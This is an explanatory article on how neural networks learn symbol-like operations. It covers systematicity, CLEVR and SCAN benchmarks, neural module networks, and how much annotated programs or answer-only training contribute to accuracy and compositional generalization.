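# Learning Symbol-Like Operations in Neural Networks, With and Without Hand-Written Programs or Extra Supervision

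## What is a symbol-like operation, and which parts of it can people supply?

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones for a collection of examples. In an ordinary computer program, by contrast, a programmer writes the operations, such as counting the members of a set, and each operation runs the same way on any set. Since the 1980s, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether neural networks can carry out operations like these, and how much help they need from people to learn them.

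A symbol-like operation is a computation that applies in the same way whatever items fill its slots. For example, filtering a set of objects by color follows the same procedure whether the color is red or purple and whether the set has three members or nine. Such operations often need variable binding, which means linking a value to a role or slot so that a later step can look up the value by its role. To process "the cat chased the dog", a system must link the cat to the role of chaser, and it must link the dog to that role if the next sentence is "the dog chased the cat". A program is an explicit sequence or tree of operations that yields the answer to one input. Systematic generalization means handling new combinations of known parts after training on only some combinations. For example, a system trained on red cubes and blue spheres should also be able to handle blue cubes.

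The amount of help people give a network with such operations varies widely. At one extreme, they write every operation and attach a correct program to each training example. At the other, they give a general-purpose network only inputs and answers. Most methods fall between these extremes.

### Why systematicity became a challenge to neural networks

Much of the debate goes back to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. It starts from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one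 can always say the other.

Their explanation was that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, that each part means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs, and that mental processes work on the arrangement of the parts. One of their examples is an operation that takes any expression of the form "P and Q" and returns P, whether P is a single letter or a long formula. A network can imitate one case with a unit labeled "A and B" that excites a unit labeled "A". But the label is only there for the human reader, and the unit has no part that stands for A. Nothing in the design makes a network that gets from "A and B" to "A" also get from "C and D" to "C".

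Their second objection concerned variable binding. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on three features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. This works for that sentence, but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" switches on the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features, such as one for being the one who loves Mary, remove this ambiguity, but then the network needs about as many features as the language has sentences.

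Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) granted that a network can be built to behave systematically. For example, an engineer could give every network that has a unit for "a stands in relation R to b" another unit for "b stands in relation R to a". They objected that this merely stipulates the result, whereas a theory of the mind should provide a mechanism that produces it. They also granted that a network can implement a symbol-processing computer. *Systematicity redux*, a later defense of the argument, combines these points into a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of thought, and if they explain it by implementing a symbol system, they are not an alternative to one. The 1988 paper does not call this a "challenge". That label came from a 1990 follow-up by Fodor and McLaughlin, as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational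 Systematicity in End-to-End Models*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to the argument that still matter. David Chalmers objected that it would rule out systematic thought in any neural network, including the brain. Aizawa, Matthews and Hadley pointed out that symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either, because it depends on their rules. A programmer can write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". The second reply seems right. If neither kind of architecture is enough by itself, the question becomes what else is needed, whether rules, training data or some form of supervision, and who has to provide it.

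### One question, worked through

The CLEVR dataset makes those ingredients easy to see, because its makers had to write all of them down. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) rendered 100,000 images of simple scenes and generated almost a million questions about them. Each scene has three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, and in one of eight colors. It can be to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another object.

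Every CLEVR question comes with a program, which is generated before the question's text. The generating software picks one of 90 question templates, fills in its blanks, and runs the resulting program on the scene graph, a complete record of the objects' attributes and positions from which the software also rendered the picture. The program's output is the answer, and a text template turns the program into English. Programs may use only a fixed list of operations, called a domain-specific language (DSL). CLEVR's has 26 operations, which filter a set by an attribute, find the objects that have a given spatial relation to another object or share its color, size, shape or material, intersect or join two sets, count, check whether a set is empty, read off an attribute, and compare numbers or attributes. Each operation has a type that specifies its inputs and output. For example, *count* takes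 a set of objects and returns an integer.

A scene contains four objects: from left to right, a blue cube, a green sphere, a red sphere and a red cube. The question is "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?" The program for this question starts with the whole scene and runs as follows.

| Step | Type of result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *scene* | set | blue cube, green sphere, red sphere, red cube |
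| *filter red* | set | red sphere, red cube |
| *filter sphere* | set | red sphere |
| *unique* | single object | the red sphere |
| *relate left* | set | blue cube, green sphere |
| *filter cube* | set | blue cube |
| *count* | integer | 1 |

The *unique* step checks that exactly one object fits the description and passes that object to the next step. If there were two red spheres, it would flag the question as ill-posed. It also binds the red sphere to the role of the object to measure from, and *relate left* would work the same way with any other object in that role.

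Someone who wants a machine to answer this question can give it a little or a lot of what is in the table. Even the list of operations helps a good deal. A designer who lists *relate left* and *filter cube* separately has already decided how to divide the task, and a learner that starts from pixels and words doesn't get that help. People can also supply the implementation, which is the code that carries out an operation such as *count*. The part of a system that runs a program is its executor, and it can be hand-written or learned. In a learned executor, each operation may have its own module, a small trainable network that the system reuses wherever the operation occurs.

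People can also supply the program for a particular question, shown in the left-hand column of the table. A correct program that accompanies a training example is called a program annotation. It specifies which operations to run and in what order, but not what each should return for this picture. Those results, the intermediate values, are in the right-hand column. A record of such steps or values is an execution trace. A trace is much more informative than an answer because it shows where a mistake occurred. If a learned *filter red* wrongly drops the red sphere, the trace shows the mistake at that step, whereas a wrong final number could result from an error at any step. Finally, people can label what is perceived, recording that the third object is a sphere, that it is red, and where it stands. A system that receives CLEVR's scene graph instead of the image has what Johnson and colleagues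 call "perfect sight".

People can supply some of these kinds of help without the others. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) fixed the list of operations by hand and supplied programs, but let the modules learn what each operation does. *Scallop* (2023) presents a language for joining neural networks to logical rules. For CLEVR, people instead wrote the rules that carry out each operation, the questions were given as programs, and small networks learned to recognize the objects. But the kinds of help are not fully separable, because anyone who has the program, a hand-written executor and the labels can compute every intermediate value without further annotation.

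| System on CLEVR | List of operations | Implementation | Program for each question | Intermediate values | Labels for objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR's own answer generator | yes | yes | yes | follow from the rest | yes |
| *Scallop* | yes | yes, as rules | yes | no | no |
| Johnson and colleagues, full annotation | yes | no, learned modules | yes, about 700,000 | no | no |
| Johnson and colleagues, partial annotation | yes | no, learned modules | for 9,000 or 18,000 questions | no | no |
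| Generic network with attention | no | no | no | no | no |

In the bottom row, "no labels" means only that the networks received no labels for CLEVR objects. The generic networks in the CLEVR study used one network to read the question and another to process the image. The image network started with weights from training on ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labeled photographs. The 2017 module system used the same image features.

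Answer-only training and end-to-end training are easily confused. In answer-only training, a system gets the final answer but no program, trace or label for intermediate symbols. End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together, using the error on its final output. Neither term specifies what the designers built in. A system trained only on answers may still include a complete DSL with a hand-written executor.

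The kinds of help also differ in how much human work they take. CLEVR's programs took no human work per question because software generated them before it generated the questions. When people ask questions in their own words, someone has to work out each program afterwards, which Johnson and colleagues call expensive. That expense is justified only if programs help more than answers alone. According to *DDRprog* (2018), clever designs quickly solved CLEVR both with program annotations and without, so the case for the extra help has to rest on something harder than CLEVR's ordinary test.

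### How researchers test for systematic generalization

Researchers usually train a network on a random selection of most of the examples and test it on the rest. This measures how well the network handles new examples similar to its training data, but puts little pressure on it to find general rules. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) traces this lack of pressure to the assumption in supervised learning that training and test data come from the same distribution.

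A test of systematic generalization divides the examples by combination instead. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a compact definition. Describe each type of example as a pair (**p**, *r*), where **p** is the set of basic parts in it and *r* is the rule that combines them. Training has to cover the parts and the rules, but the set of pairs in training and the set of pairs in the test must have no member in common:

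C_train ∩ C_test = ∅

The best-known test of this sort is SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The word "after" reverses the order of two commands, and "around" makes the agent turn full circle, acting at each quarter turn. A short set of rules covers every command. The rule for "twice", for example, is to translate whatever comes before it and write the result two times.

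Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were the standard design for language at the time. These networks read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants, each with five random starts, and split the commands in several ways.

| Split | Commands kept for the test | Accuracy of the best network overall | Accuracy of the best network for this split |
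|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Length | all that need 24 to 48 actions (training stops at 22) | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | all longer commands that contain "turn left" | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | all longer commands that contain "jump" | 0.08% | 1.2% |

On the length split, the few successes were nearly all on the shortest of the new sequences. To test whether the networks failed because they ended their outputs too early, Lake and Baroni forced them to continue to the correct length. Accuracy rose only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the network that was best overall, but from 20.8% to 60.2% for the one that was best on this split.

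The "jump" split comes closest to testing Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument experimentally. The training data included "jump" only by itself, in about a tenth of all presentations, along with all the commands that can be built from the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" knows what "jump twice" means, but the networks got almost no commands of this kind right. The networks' internal state for "run" was close to the state for "look" (a cosine similarity of 0.73), while the nearest neighbor of "jump" was "run", at 0.15. This suggests that the networks had not learned to treat "jump" like the other verbs, so what they had learned about "twice" did not carry over to it.

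The network did much better on "turn left" because the action LTURN appears throughout the training data, for instance in the output for "walk left". It still made some odd errors. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, it handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

A learner that only sees "jump" by itself has no evidence that it is a verb like "walk", and Lake and Baroni conceded that the "jump" split may be too demanding for this reason. They therefore added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 4.1% with 4 added commands, 15.3% with 8, 70.2% with 16, and 89.9% with 32. A system that had the rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples. Still, the steady improvement suggests that the networks are not simply incapable of generalizing. This fits the view of Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in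 *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, that networks sometimes generalize and the useful question is under what conditions they do.

All these figures are out of date. Later systems solve SCAN, and Lake has since co-written a much more favorable assessment. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) finds that a gap in compositional ability between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever.

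### Why a high score on a random split proves little

The contrast between the rows of the SCAN table is still relevant. The same network design scores 99.7% on one split and 0.08% on another, even though both splits use the same grammar. Anyone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the network had learned the rules.

The random split is easy because most SCAN commands are two shorter commands joined by "and" or "after", and the network only has to combine halves it has already seen in training. Lake and Baroni found that the network got about 54% of test commands right when trained on only 2% of the commands, and about 93% when trained on 4%. Even in the 2% sample, every one of these shorter commands in the test set also occurred in training, eight times on average.

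CLEVR shows the same thing with pictures. Johnson and colleagues trained generic networks on a version in which all cubes were gray, blue, brown or yellow and all cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan, then tested them with the two palettes swapped. The strongest network's accuracy on the color of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. Its accuracy on the color of spheres, which came in all eight colors throughout, hardly changed. The network had evidently learned which colors go with which shapes, and testing on a random split would not have revealed this.

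A system can also answer correctly without correctly carrying out every step in the question. In the four-object scene above, a system that mistakes the green sphere for the red one still answers 1, because the blue cube is to the left of both. The simpler question "How many cubes are left of anything?" also has the answer 1. Johnson and colleagues pruned CLEVR's programs in this way to find the shortest version that gives the same answer in the same scene. For questions about an object's attributes, the networks' errors rose with the length of the pruned program but showed no such link to the length of the original.

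The gap between random and systematic tests persists in newer designs. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained seven Transformers, the design behind today's language models, on 30 million puzzles in which the network must find a series of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. The largest, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out set. It solved 55.3% of puzzles built so that moves cancel or mask one another in rule-like ways, and 15.8% of the hardest third. The gap appeared even when solutions were no longer than those in training, so length alone does not explain it.

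Qi and colleagues also criticize SCAN itself. A SCAN command already specifies the actions and their order, so the network only has to read off a combination it is given. When they made their own puzzles similar by revealing all the moves but the last, accuracy returned to about its level on the ordinary test. This is a fair reason not to treat success on SCAN as conclusive.

The generalization a split requires depends on what it withholds from training. Vegner and colleagues grade splits on Robert Hadley's 1994 scale. Weak systematicity covers new sentences whose words all appear in positions they had in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires handling a word in a new position, such as "Mary" as a subject when it appeared only as an object in training. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random split tests only weak systematicity,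 that the length split tests at least quasi-systematicity, and that the "jump" split aims at strong systematicity, but without embedded clauses. They add that a good score on even the "jump" split does not show how a network works internally, since Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modeling tricks are enough to get one.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) observes that there is still no agreed procedure for testing compositional generalization, and scores from different train-test splits are hard to compare. The main reason for supplying operations and programs is the idea that explicit rules and reusable parts help with unfamiliar combinations. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats this idea as a hypothesis that researchers still have to test, though it lists some encouraging results,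 including systems that generalize from adding short numbers to adding longer ones.

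## How much does a model gain from annotated programs?

CLEVR supplies a correct program for every question, so researchers can train a system with all of the programs, a few thousand of them or none, and compare the results. But a network can use a program only if it has parts that correspond to the program's steps. Networks with such parts appeared about a year before CLEVR, and they took their plans from a grammar parser.

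### Networks assembled for each question

A neural module network is assembled for each question from small trained modules. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea with five types of module. Most of them work on attention maps, which are grids over the image with high numbers wherever there is something relevant.

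- *Attend* looks at the image and marks, for example, the red things.
- *Re-attend* turns one map into another, for example by moving the marked region upward for "above".
- *Combine* merges two maps, for example by keeping only their overlap.
- *Classify* looks at the marked part of the image and returns a label, such as a color.
- *Measure* looks only at the map and returns a number or a yes or no.

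To answer "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two *attend* modules mark the red shapes and the circles. Then *re-attend* shifts the circle map upward, *combine* keeps the overlap with the red shapes, and *measure* checks whether anything is left.

The layout specifies which modules are used and how they connect. To produce it, the system runs each question through the Stanford Parser, a ready-made program that finds the grammatical relations between words. Hand-written rules then reduce the parse to a short expression. For example, "Is there a circle next to a square?" becomes *is(circle, next-to(square))*. The innermost terms become *attend* modules, and the intermediate ones become *re-attend* or *combine* modules, depending on how many inputs they have. The outermost term becomes *measure* for a yes-or-no question and *classify* for any other.

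People design the modules and the rules for arranging them, but training determines what each module does. At the start, nothing makes the module labeled *attend[red]* respond to red. Training adjusts all the modules together using the error in the final answer. Because the same module is used in many questions, finding red things is the behavior that works best across them. The method needs no program annotations, but it does depend on a parser trained on existing linguistic resources, which is an easily overlooked form of help.

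Andreas and colleagues tested the method on SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about simple arrangements of colored shapes. It scored 90.6%, against 65.3% for a generic network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When they trained it without any questions that need six modules, it still got 89.7% of those questions right. On real photographs it did only slightly better than earlier systems (55.1% against 54.1%), and it needed a separate recurrent network that read the whole question. Without that network, accuracy on the development set dropped from 54.8% to 42.7%.

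The parser was a weak point. It analyzed most simple questions correctly, but it turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into *be(people, likely)*. CLEVR's questions are much longer than those in SHAPES, and Johnson and colleagues reported that the parser failed on them. They replaced it with a network that learns to write programs, which raised the question of how many annotated programs the network needs for training.

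### Learning to write the program

The 2017 system has two parts. The first, the program generator, is a recurrent network that translates the question into a sequence of operations. Each operation takes a known number of inputs, so the system can rebuild the program's tree from this sequence. For "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?", the correct output is *count, filter cube, relate left, unique, filter sphere, filter red, scene*, with the last operation to run listed first.

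The second part, the executor, has one module for each operation and connects them as the program specifies. Andreas and colleagues had designed each type of module separately, whereas Johnson and colleagues used one generic design, with a small addition for operations that take two inputs. All module inputs and outputs are blocks of numbers of the same size, with 128 numbers for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid over the image. Any module can therefore use any other's output as input, and a new operation needs no new design. But people can't easily interpret what one module passes to the next.

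Training has three stages when only some questions have programs:

1. **Seed programs.** The generator learns from a small set of questions with their correct programs.
2. **Answers.** The generator stays fixed and writes a program for every training question. The modules run these programs and learn from the errors in the answers.
3. **Joint tuning.** Both parts continue training on answers alone. The generator's choice of an operation is all-or-nothing, so the usual way of tracing an error back through a network can't reach it. The system instead tries out programs and makes the ones that led to correct answers more likely, a technique called REINFORCE.

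If every question has a program, researchers can train the generator and the modules separately on the correct programs. With all 700,000 programs, the system answered 96.9% of CLEVR's test questions correctly. It scored 95.4% with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000. The best of the generic networks that Johnson and colleagues trained for comparison scored 73.2%. People scored 92.6% on 5,500 questions, with each answer decided by a majority vote of three crowd workers.

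The generator did more than memorize its 18,000 seed programs, because they make up at most 4% of the roughly 450,000 different programs in CLEVR. But all the questions come from 90 templates, so the seed programs average about 200 per template. A further experiment suggests that this coverage matters. Johnson and colleagues trained the system only on templates whose programs averaged fewer than 16 steps. It then got 95.9% of short questions right but only 55.3% of long ones. A generic network trained on the same short questions got 64.3% of the long ones right. The generator had learned to write short programs, and it often referred to the right objects but left out steps. Further training on answers to short and long questions, without any new programs, raised the system's accuracy on long questions to 77.8%, compared with 67.8% for the generic network.

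Although a model can learn a lot from answers, Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to train the program generator and the modules together from the start because each depends on the other. Before the modules are trained, even a correct program may produce a wrong answer, so the generator earns no reward for it. The modules also have to learn to produce right answers from programs that may not match the question. If the generator writes *filter red* for a question about blue things, for example, training on the correct answer pushes the red module toward finding blue things. Seed programs help because the modules can then learn from programs that are mostly right.

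### Three other ways to divide the work

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) proposed End-to-End Module Networks in *Learning to Reason* at about the same time, and their experiments give the clearest measure of what programs add to one design. They kept specialized modules that pass attention maps to each other, but replaced the parser with a network that predicts the layout. This network also picks out the words of the question that are relevant to each module, so one *find* module can handle every color and shape. For training, hand-written rules converted CLEVR's programs into layouts for the network to imitate. The network could then search for better layouts, guided only by the error in its answers.

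With answers alone, this system scored 69.0% on CLEVR, hardly more than the 68.5% of a generic attention network in the same comparison. Imitating layouts raised this to 78.9%, and searching afterwards raised it to 83.7%. The programs therefore added about 15 percentage points with the same modules. The gain was largest on yes-or-no questions about whether two objects share an attribute. The version trained on answers alone scored between 49% and 54% on these, close to guessing, while the full version scored between 83% and 93%. On the much simpler SHAPES questions, the system scored 96.2% with answers alone and 100% with imitation.

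The layouts people derived from the programs weren't ideal either. After learning to imitate them, the system scored 52.5% on questions that compare colors, and searching for better layouts raised this to 82.8%. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the search added a *filter* module that removed attention from the empty background before a comparison.

*Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) kept the 2017 program generator but redesigned each type of module separately. Modules that pick out objects pass on only a mask, which gives each cell a number between 0 and 1. The modules for "and" and "or" are hand-written as the minimum and maximum of two masks, so they don't learn anything. A module for "left of" has to carry information across the whole image, so its design lets every cell influence every other. The system trained on the correct program for every question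 and reached 98.7% accuracy.

Because people can read the masks, Mascharka and colleagues could see that faint attention fell on the background and that the 14-by-14 grid blurred objects close together. Penalizing stray attention and using a 28-by-28 grid raised accuracy to 99.1%. The 2017 system reached 96.9% with the same 700,000 programs, so at least part of its remaining error came from its modules, and more annotation would not have removed that part.

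The third approach uses an executor with no learned parts. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, wrote all its operations in Python. One set of networks outlines each object in the image and records its color, material, size, shape and position. Another network translates the question into a program, which the Python code runs on the list of objects.

NS-VQA needs very few annotated programs. It scored 74.4% with one program from each of the 90 templates, 89.5% with two from each, and 99.8% with three from each (270 in total). In each case, the question network then continued training with REINFORCE on the answers to the remaining training questions. NS-VQA probably needs so few programs largely because its executor is hand-written. The executor's operations are correct from the start, so a correct program is always rewarded if the objects are recorded correctly. This removes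 one side of the circular dependency that made joint training difficult in the 2017 system.

NS-VQA needs other labels instead. Its vision networks trained on 4,000 images of three to ten objects each, with the outline, four attributes and three-dimensional position of every object labeled. That is between 12,000 and 40,000 labeled objects. Yi and colleagues generated the images with CLEVR's own software, so the labels took almost no extra work, but someone would have to supply them for photographs. The method also reached 87.3% with 500 programs on scenes from the video game Minecraft, but this was another artificial world, and Yi and colleagues again generated the scenes, questions and programs. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) object that NS-VQA relies heavily on prior knowledge of the task and could need much more adaptation elsewhere than a generic network. When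 Johnson and colleagues released CLEVR, they warned that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of its world might do well on the dataset and still fail in real settings.

### What the programs bought

While these systems were improving, three others reached similar scores without any programs. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, presented the Relation Network. It treats each cell of a grid over the image as an object *o* and applies the same small network *g* to every pair of objects together with the question *q*. It adds up the results, and a second network *f* turns the sum into an answer:

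answer = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) ), summed over all pairs i, j

This design builds the comparison of pairs into the network, but the network has to learn what to compare. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the question to adjust the strength of features inside an image network. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) presents MAC, which repeats one general reasoning step several times.

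| System | Programs in training | Other labels | Parts that people wrote or designed for the task | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic network with attention | none | ImageNet photographs | none | 73.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, answers only | none | ImageNet photographs | a design for each type of module | 69.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, imitation and search | about 700,000 | ImageNet photographs | module designs, rules for turning programs into layouts | 83.7% |
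| Johnson and colleagues | 9,000 | ImageNet photographs | list of operations | 88.6% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 18,000 | ImageNet photographs | list of operations | 95.4% |
| Johnson and colleagues | about 700,000 | ImageNet photographs | list of operations | 96.9% |
| Mascharka and colleagues | about 700,000 | ImageNet photographs | module designs, fixed "and" and "or" | 99.1% |
| NS-VQA | 270 | every object in 4,000 images | the whole executor | 99.8% |
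| Relation Network | none | none | comparison of all pairs | 95.5% |
| FiLM | none | none | none | 97.6% |
| MAC | none | ImageNet photographs | a repeated reasoning step | 98.9% |
| People | – | – | – | 92.6% |

Annotation is therefore unnecessary on CLEVR's ordinary test. MAC does better without programs than the 2017 module system does with 700,000, and comes within a percentage point of NS-VQA. Santoro and colleagues point out that the Relation Network also beats the versions of the 2017 system trained with 9,000 and 18,000 programs, though it beats the 18,000-program version by only a tenth of a point. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the programs, because the networks differ in many other ways. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, which held the modules fixed, programs helped a great deal. Both results make sense if the value of programs depends on the network. A system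 that has to choose a separate layout for each question is hard to train from answers, and programs help it overcome that difficulty, which FiLM and MAC avoid because they have no separate layout to choose.

Programs might still reduce the number of questions and answers a system needs. Hudson and Manning trained several systems on a random tenth of CLEVR, or 70,000 questions. MAC scored 85.5%, and the others, including the 2017 module system with its programs, scored between 49.0% and 54.9%. Always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question scores 42.1%. NS-VQA reached 99.8% with only 9,000 questions and answers when all of them had programs. Programs alone don't seem to let a system learn from few questions. The modules in the 2017 system had to learn what each operation does from answers, whereas NS-VQA's operations were built in and its vision component was trained on labeled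 objects.

Labeled objects weren't enough to eliminate the errors of the Relation Network, which has no hand-written executor. When Santoro and colleagues gave it an exact description of every object instead of the image, its accuracy on CLEVR was 96.4%, compared with 95.5% from pixels. Most of its errors from pixels therefore probably had little to do with vision. A hand-written executor avoids these non-visual errors as long as it gets the right program.

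Programs may even have been a disadvantage on questions that people wrote. Johnson and colleagues asked crowd workers to write questions about CLEVR images that a smart robot would find hard to answer. They used about 18,000 of these questions, none of which had programs, to fine-tune systems already trained on CLEVR.

| System | Before tuning on human questions | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, 18,000 programs | 54.0% | 66.6% |
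| FiLM | 56.6% | 75.9% |
| MAC | 57.4% | 81.5% |

NS-VQA reached at most 67.8% after tuning. It likely trails FiLM and MAC because it relies on a fixed list of operations, which they don't have. "What color is the object with a unique shape?" needs an operation that isn't on CLEVR's list, so a module system can only approximate it with the operations it has. NS-VQA did need fewer programs than the 2017 system on this test. With 500 programs each, NS-VQA scored 67.8% and the 2017 system scored 49.2%.

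Programs clearly provide a plan that people can read and check. The plan is only useful if it is right, and a high score on answers doesn't guarantee that. Yi and colleagues found that the 2017 system, with 9,000 annotations, answered 88.6% of questions correctly but wrote the correct program for only about half. It tended to write long, wrong programs that happened to give the right answer. NS-VQA wrote 88% of programs correctly with 500 annotations. These counts are somewhat strict because only an exact match counts as correct, even though two different programs can do the same thing.

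### Programs do not separate color from shape

The strongest reason to expect more from programs is that they name each concept separately. A program for a question about red cubes has one step for red and another for cubes, so a system trained on such programs might handle new pairings of color and shape. CLEVR's compositional generalization test, CoGenT, checks this by swapping the color palettes of cubes and cylinders after training, while spheres keep all eight colors.

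| System | Programs in training | Familiar pairings | Reversed pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic network with attention | none | 80.3% | 68.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 18,000 | 96.6% | 73.7% |
| FiLM | none | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Mascharka and colleagues | all | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| NS-VQA | 500 | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| NS-VQA, shape from gray images | 500 | 99.6% | 98.4% |

The 2017 module system's accuracy falls by 23 percentage points when the pairings of color and shape change. FiLM, which is trained without programs, does slightly better on the reversed pairings. Perez and colleagues note that the program annotations include explicit steps for filtering by color and by shape, but these evidently weren't enough for the module system to generalize to new pairings.

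An annotation gives a module its name and its place in the program, but the module learns its behavior from errors in the answers. In the training images, every gray, blue, brown or yellow object that isn't a sphere is a cube. A *filter cube* module that marks every non-sphere in those colors therefore never makes a mistake, so training doesn't correct it. Johnson and colleagues likewise point out that training doesn't push a system to learn that "red" refers to color and not to shape if the system never sees a red cube.

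Mascharka and colleagues measured this in their own modules. The probability of identifying an object's shape correctly fell from 0.90 on familiar pairings of color and shape to 0.22 on reversed ones, while for color it fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. In one image, the module for cubes missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder, but the module for brown found both brown objects. The difference is probably due to the spheres. In training, brown appears on both cubes and spheres, so it isn't tied to one shape, but color alone is enough to tell cubes from cylinders.

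NS-VQA does worst on the reversed pairings because its vision network had learned to identify shapes by their colors. Its operations were exactly right, but the executor ran them on a list with the wrong shapes. Yi and colleagues confirmed this by giving the part that recognizes shape only gray versions of the images. Accuracy on the reversed pairings rose to 98.4% without training on any of those pairings. The fix worked because its designers knew that an object's shape doesn't depend on its color and built this knowledge into the network.

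Training on more varied examples also helps, and it doesn't require programs. After further training on 30,000 questions about 3,000 images with reversed pairings, the 2017 system scored 92.7% on those pairings, but its accuracy on the original ones fell from 96.6% to 76.1%. FiLM similarly scored 96.9% on the reversed pairings and 80.8% on the original ones. The system of Mascharka and colleagues scored 96.3% on the reversed pairings and kept 96.9% on the original ones. Programs can't explain why it stayed accurate on the original pairings, since the 2017 system had also trained with them. The specialized design of its modules is a more likely explanation.

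## Can a model find the program when it is told only the answer?

Semantic parsing is the translation of sentences into programs that a computer can run. Annotating sentences with programs requires knowing a formal language, whereas almost anyone can answer a question about a picture, so around 2010 researchers began training systems on answers alone. People still supplied the list of operations and usually the code for each one, but the system had to find the program for each sentence. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) describes two difficulties. There are so many possible programs that a right one is hard to find. In addition, some wrong programs, called spurious programs, give the right answer to a training example by chance, and a system that learns from them learns the wrong meaning for the sentence.

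### Rewarding programs that give the right answer

Let *x* be a question with its picture, and *z* a program. A network with weights θ gives each program a probability p(z | x), which is the product of the probabilities of its successive steps. The reward R(z) is 1 if the program returns the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training then tries to increase the expected reward, which is the total probability of all programs that return the right answer:

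J(θ) = Σ p(z | x) R(z), summed over all programs z

Running a program is all-or-nothing, but the probabilities change smoothly with the weights. The direction in which J increases fastest is therefore well defined:

∇J = E[ R(z) ∇ log p(z | x) ], with z drawn from p(z | x)

No system can run every program, so REINFORCE estimates this average from a sample of *B* programs:

∇J ≈ (1/B) Σ (R(z) − c) ∇ log p(z | x), summed over the sample

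The constant *c* is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Programs with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If the right program has a probability of 0.001, the system must sample about a thousand programs to find it once.

*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) compares REINFORCE with the older method of maximum marginal likelihood. REINFORCE maximizes the sum of J over the training examples, while maximum marginal likelihood maximizes the product, which gives more influence to examples on which the network rarely succeeds. Maximum marginal likelihood also usually finds programs by beam search, which extends many partial programs one step at a time and keeps the most probable. If one program has nearly all the probability, REINFORCE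 samples it again and again, but beam search still tries others.

### Mixing operations instead of choosing one

Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Programmer*, avoided sampling altogether. Their system answers questions about tables of numbers in four steps. At each step, the network gives a probability α to every built-in operation and a probability β to every column. It runs all the operations and adds up their results in proportion to these probabilities. For questions whose answer is a number, the result of a step is:

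answer = α(count) · count + α(difference) · difference + Σ α(sum) β(j) · sum(j), summed over columns j

Suppose three rows of a one-column table are selected and their numbers add up to 30. If the network gives *count* a probability of 0.6 and *sum* a probability of 0.4, its answer is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.8. If the right answer is 3, moving probability from *sum* to *count* reduces the error, and ordinary gradient descent can determine the direction of this change from a single example. Rows are also selected softly, so a row with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the count. At test time the network uses only the most probable operation and column at each step, so it runs a real program.

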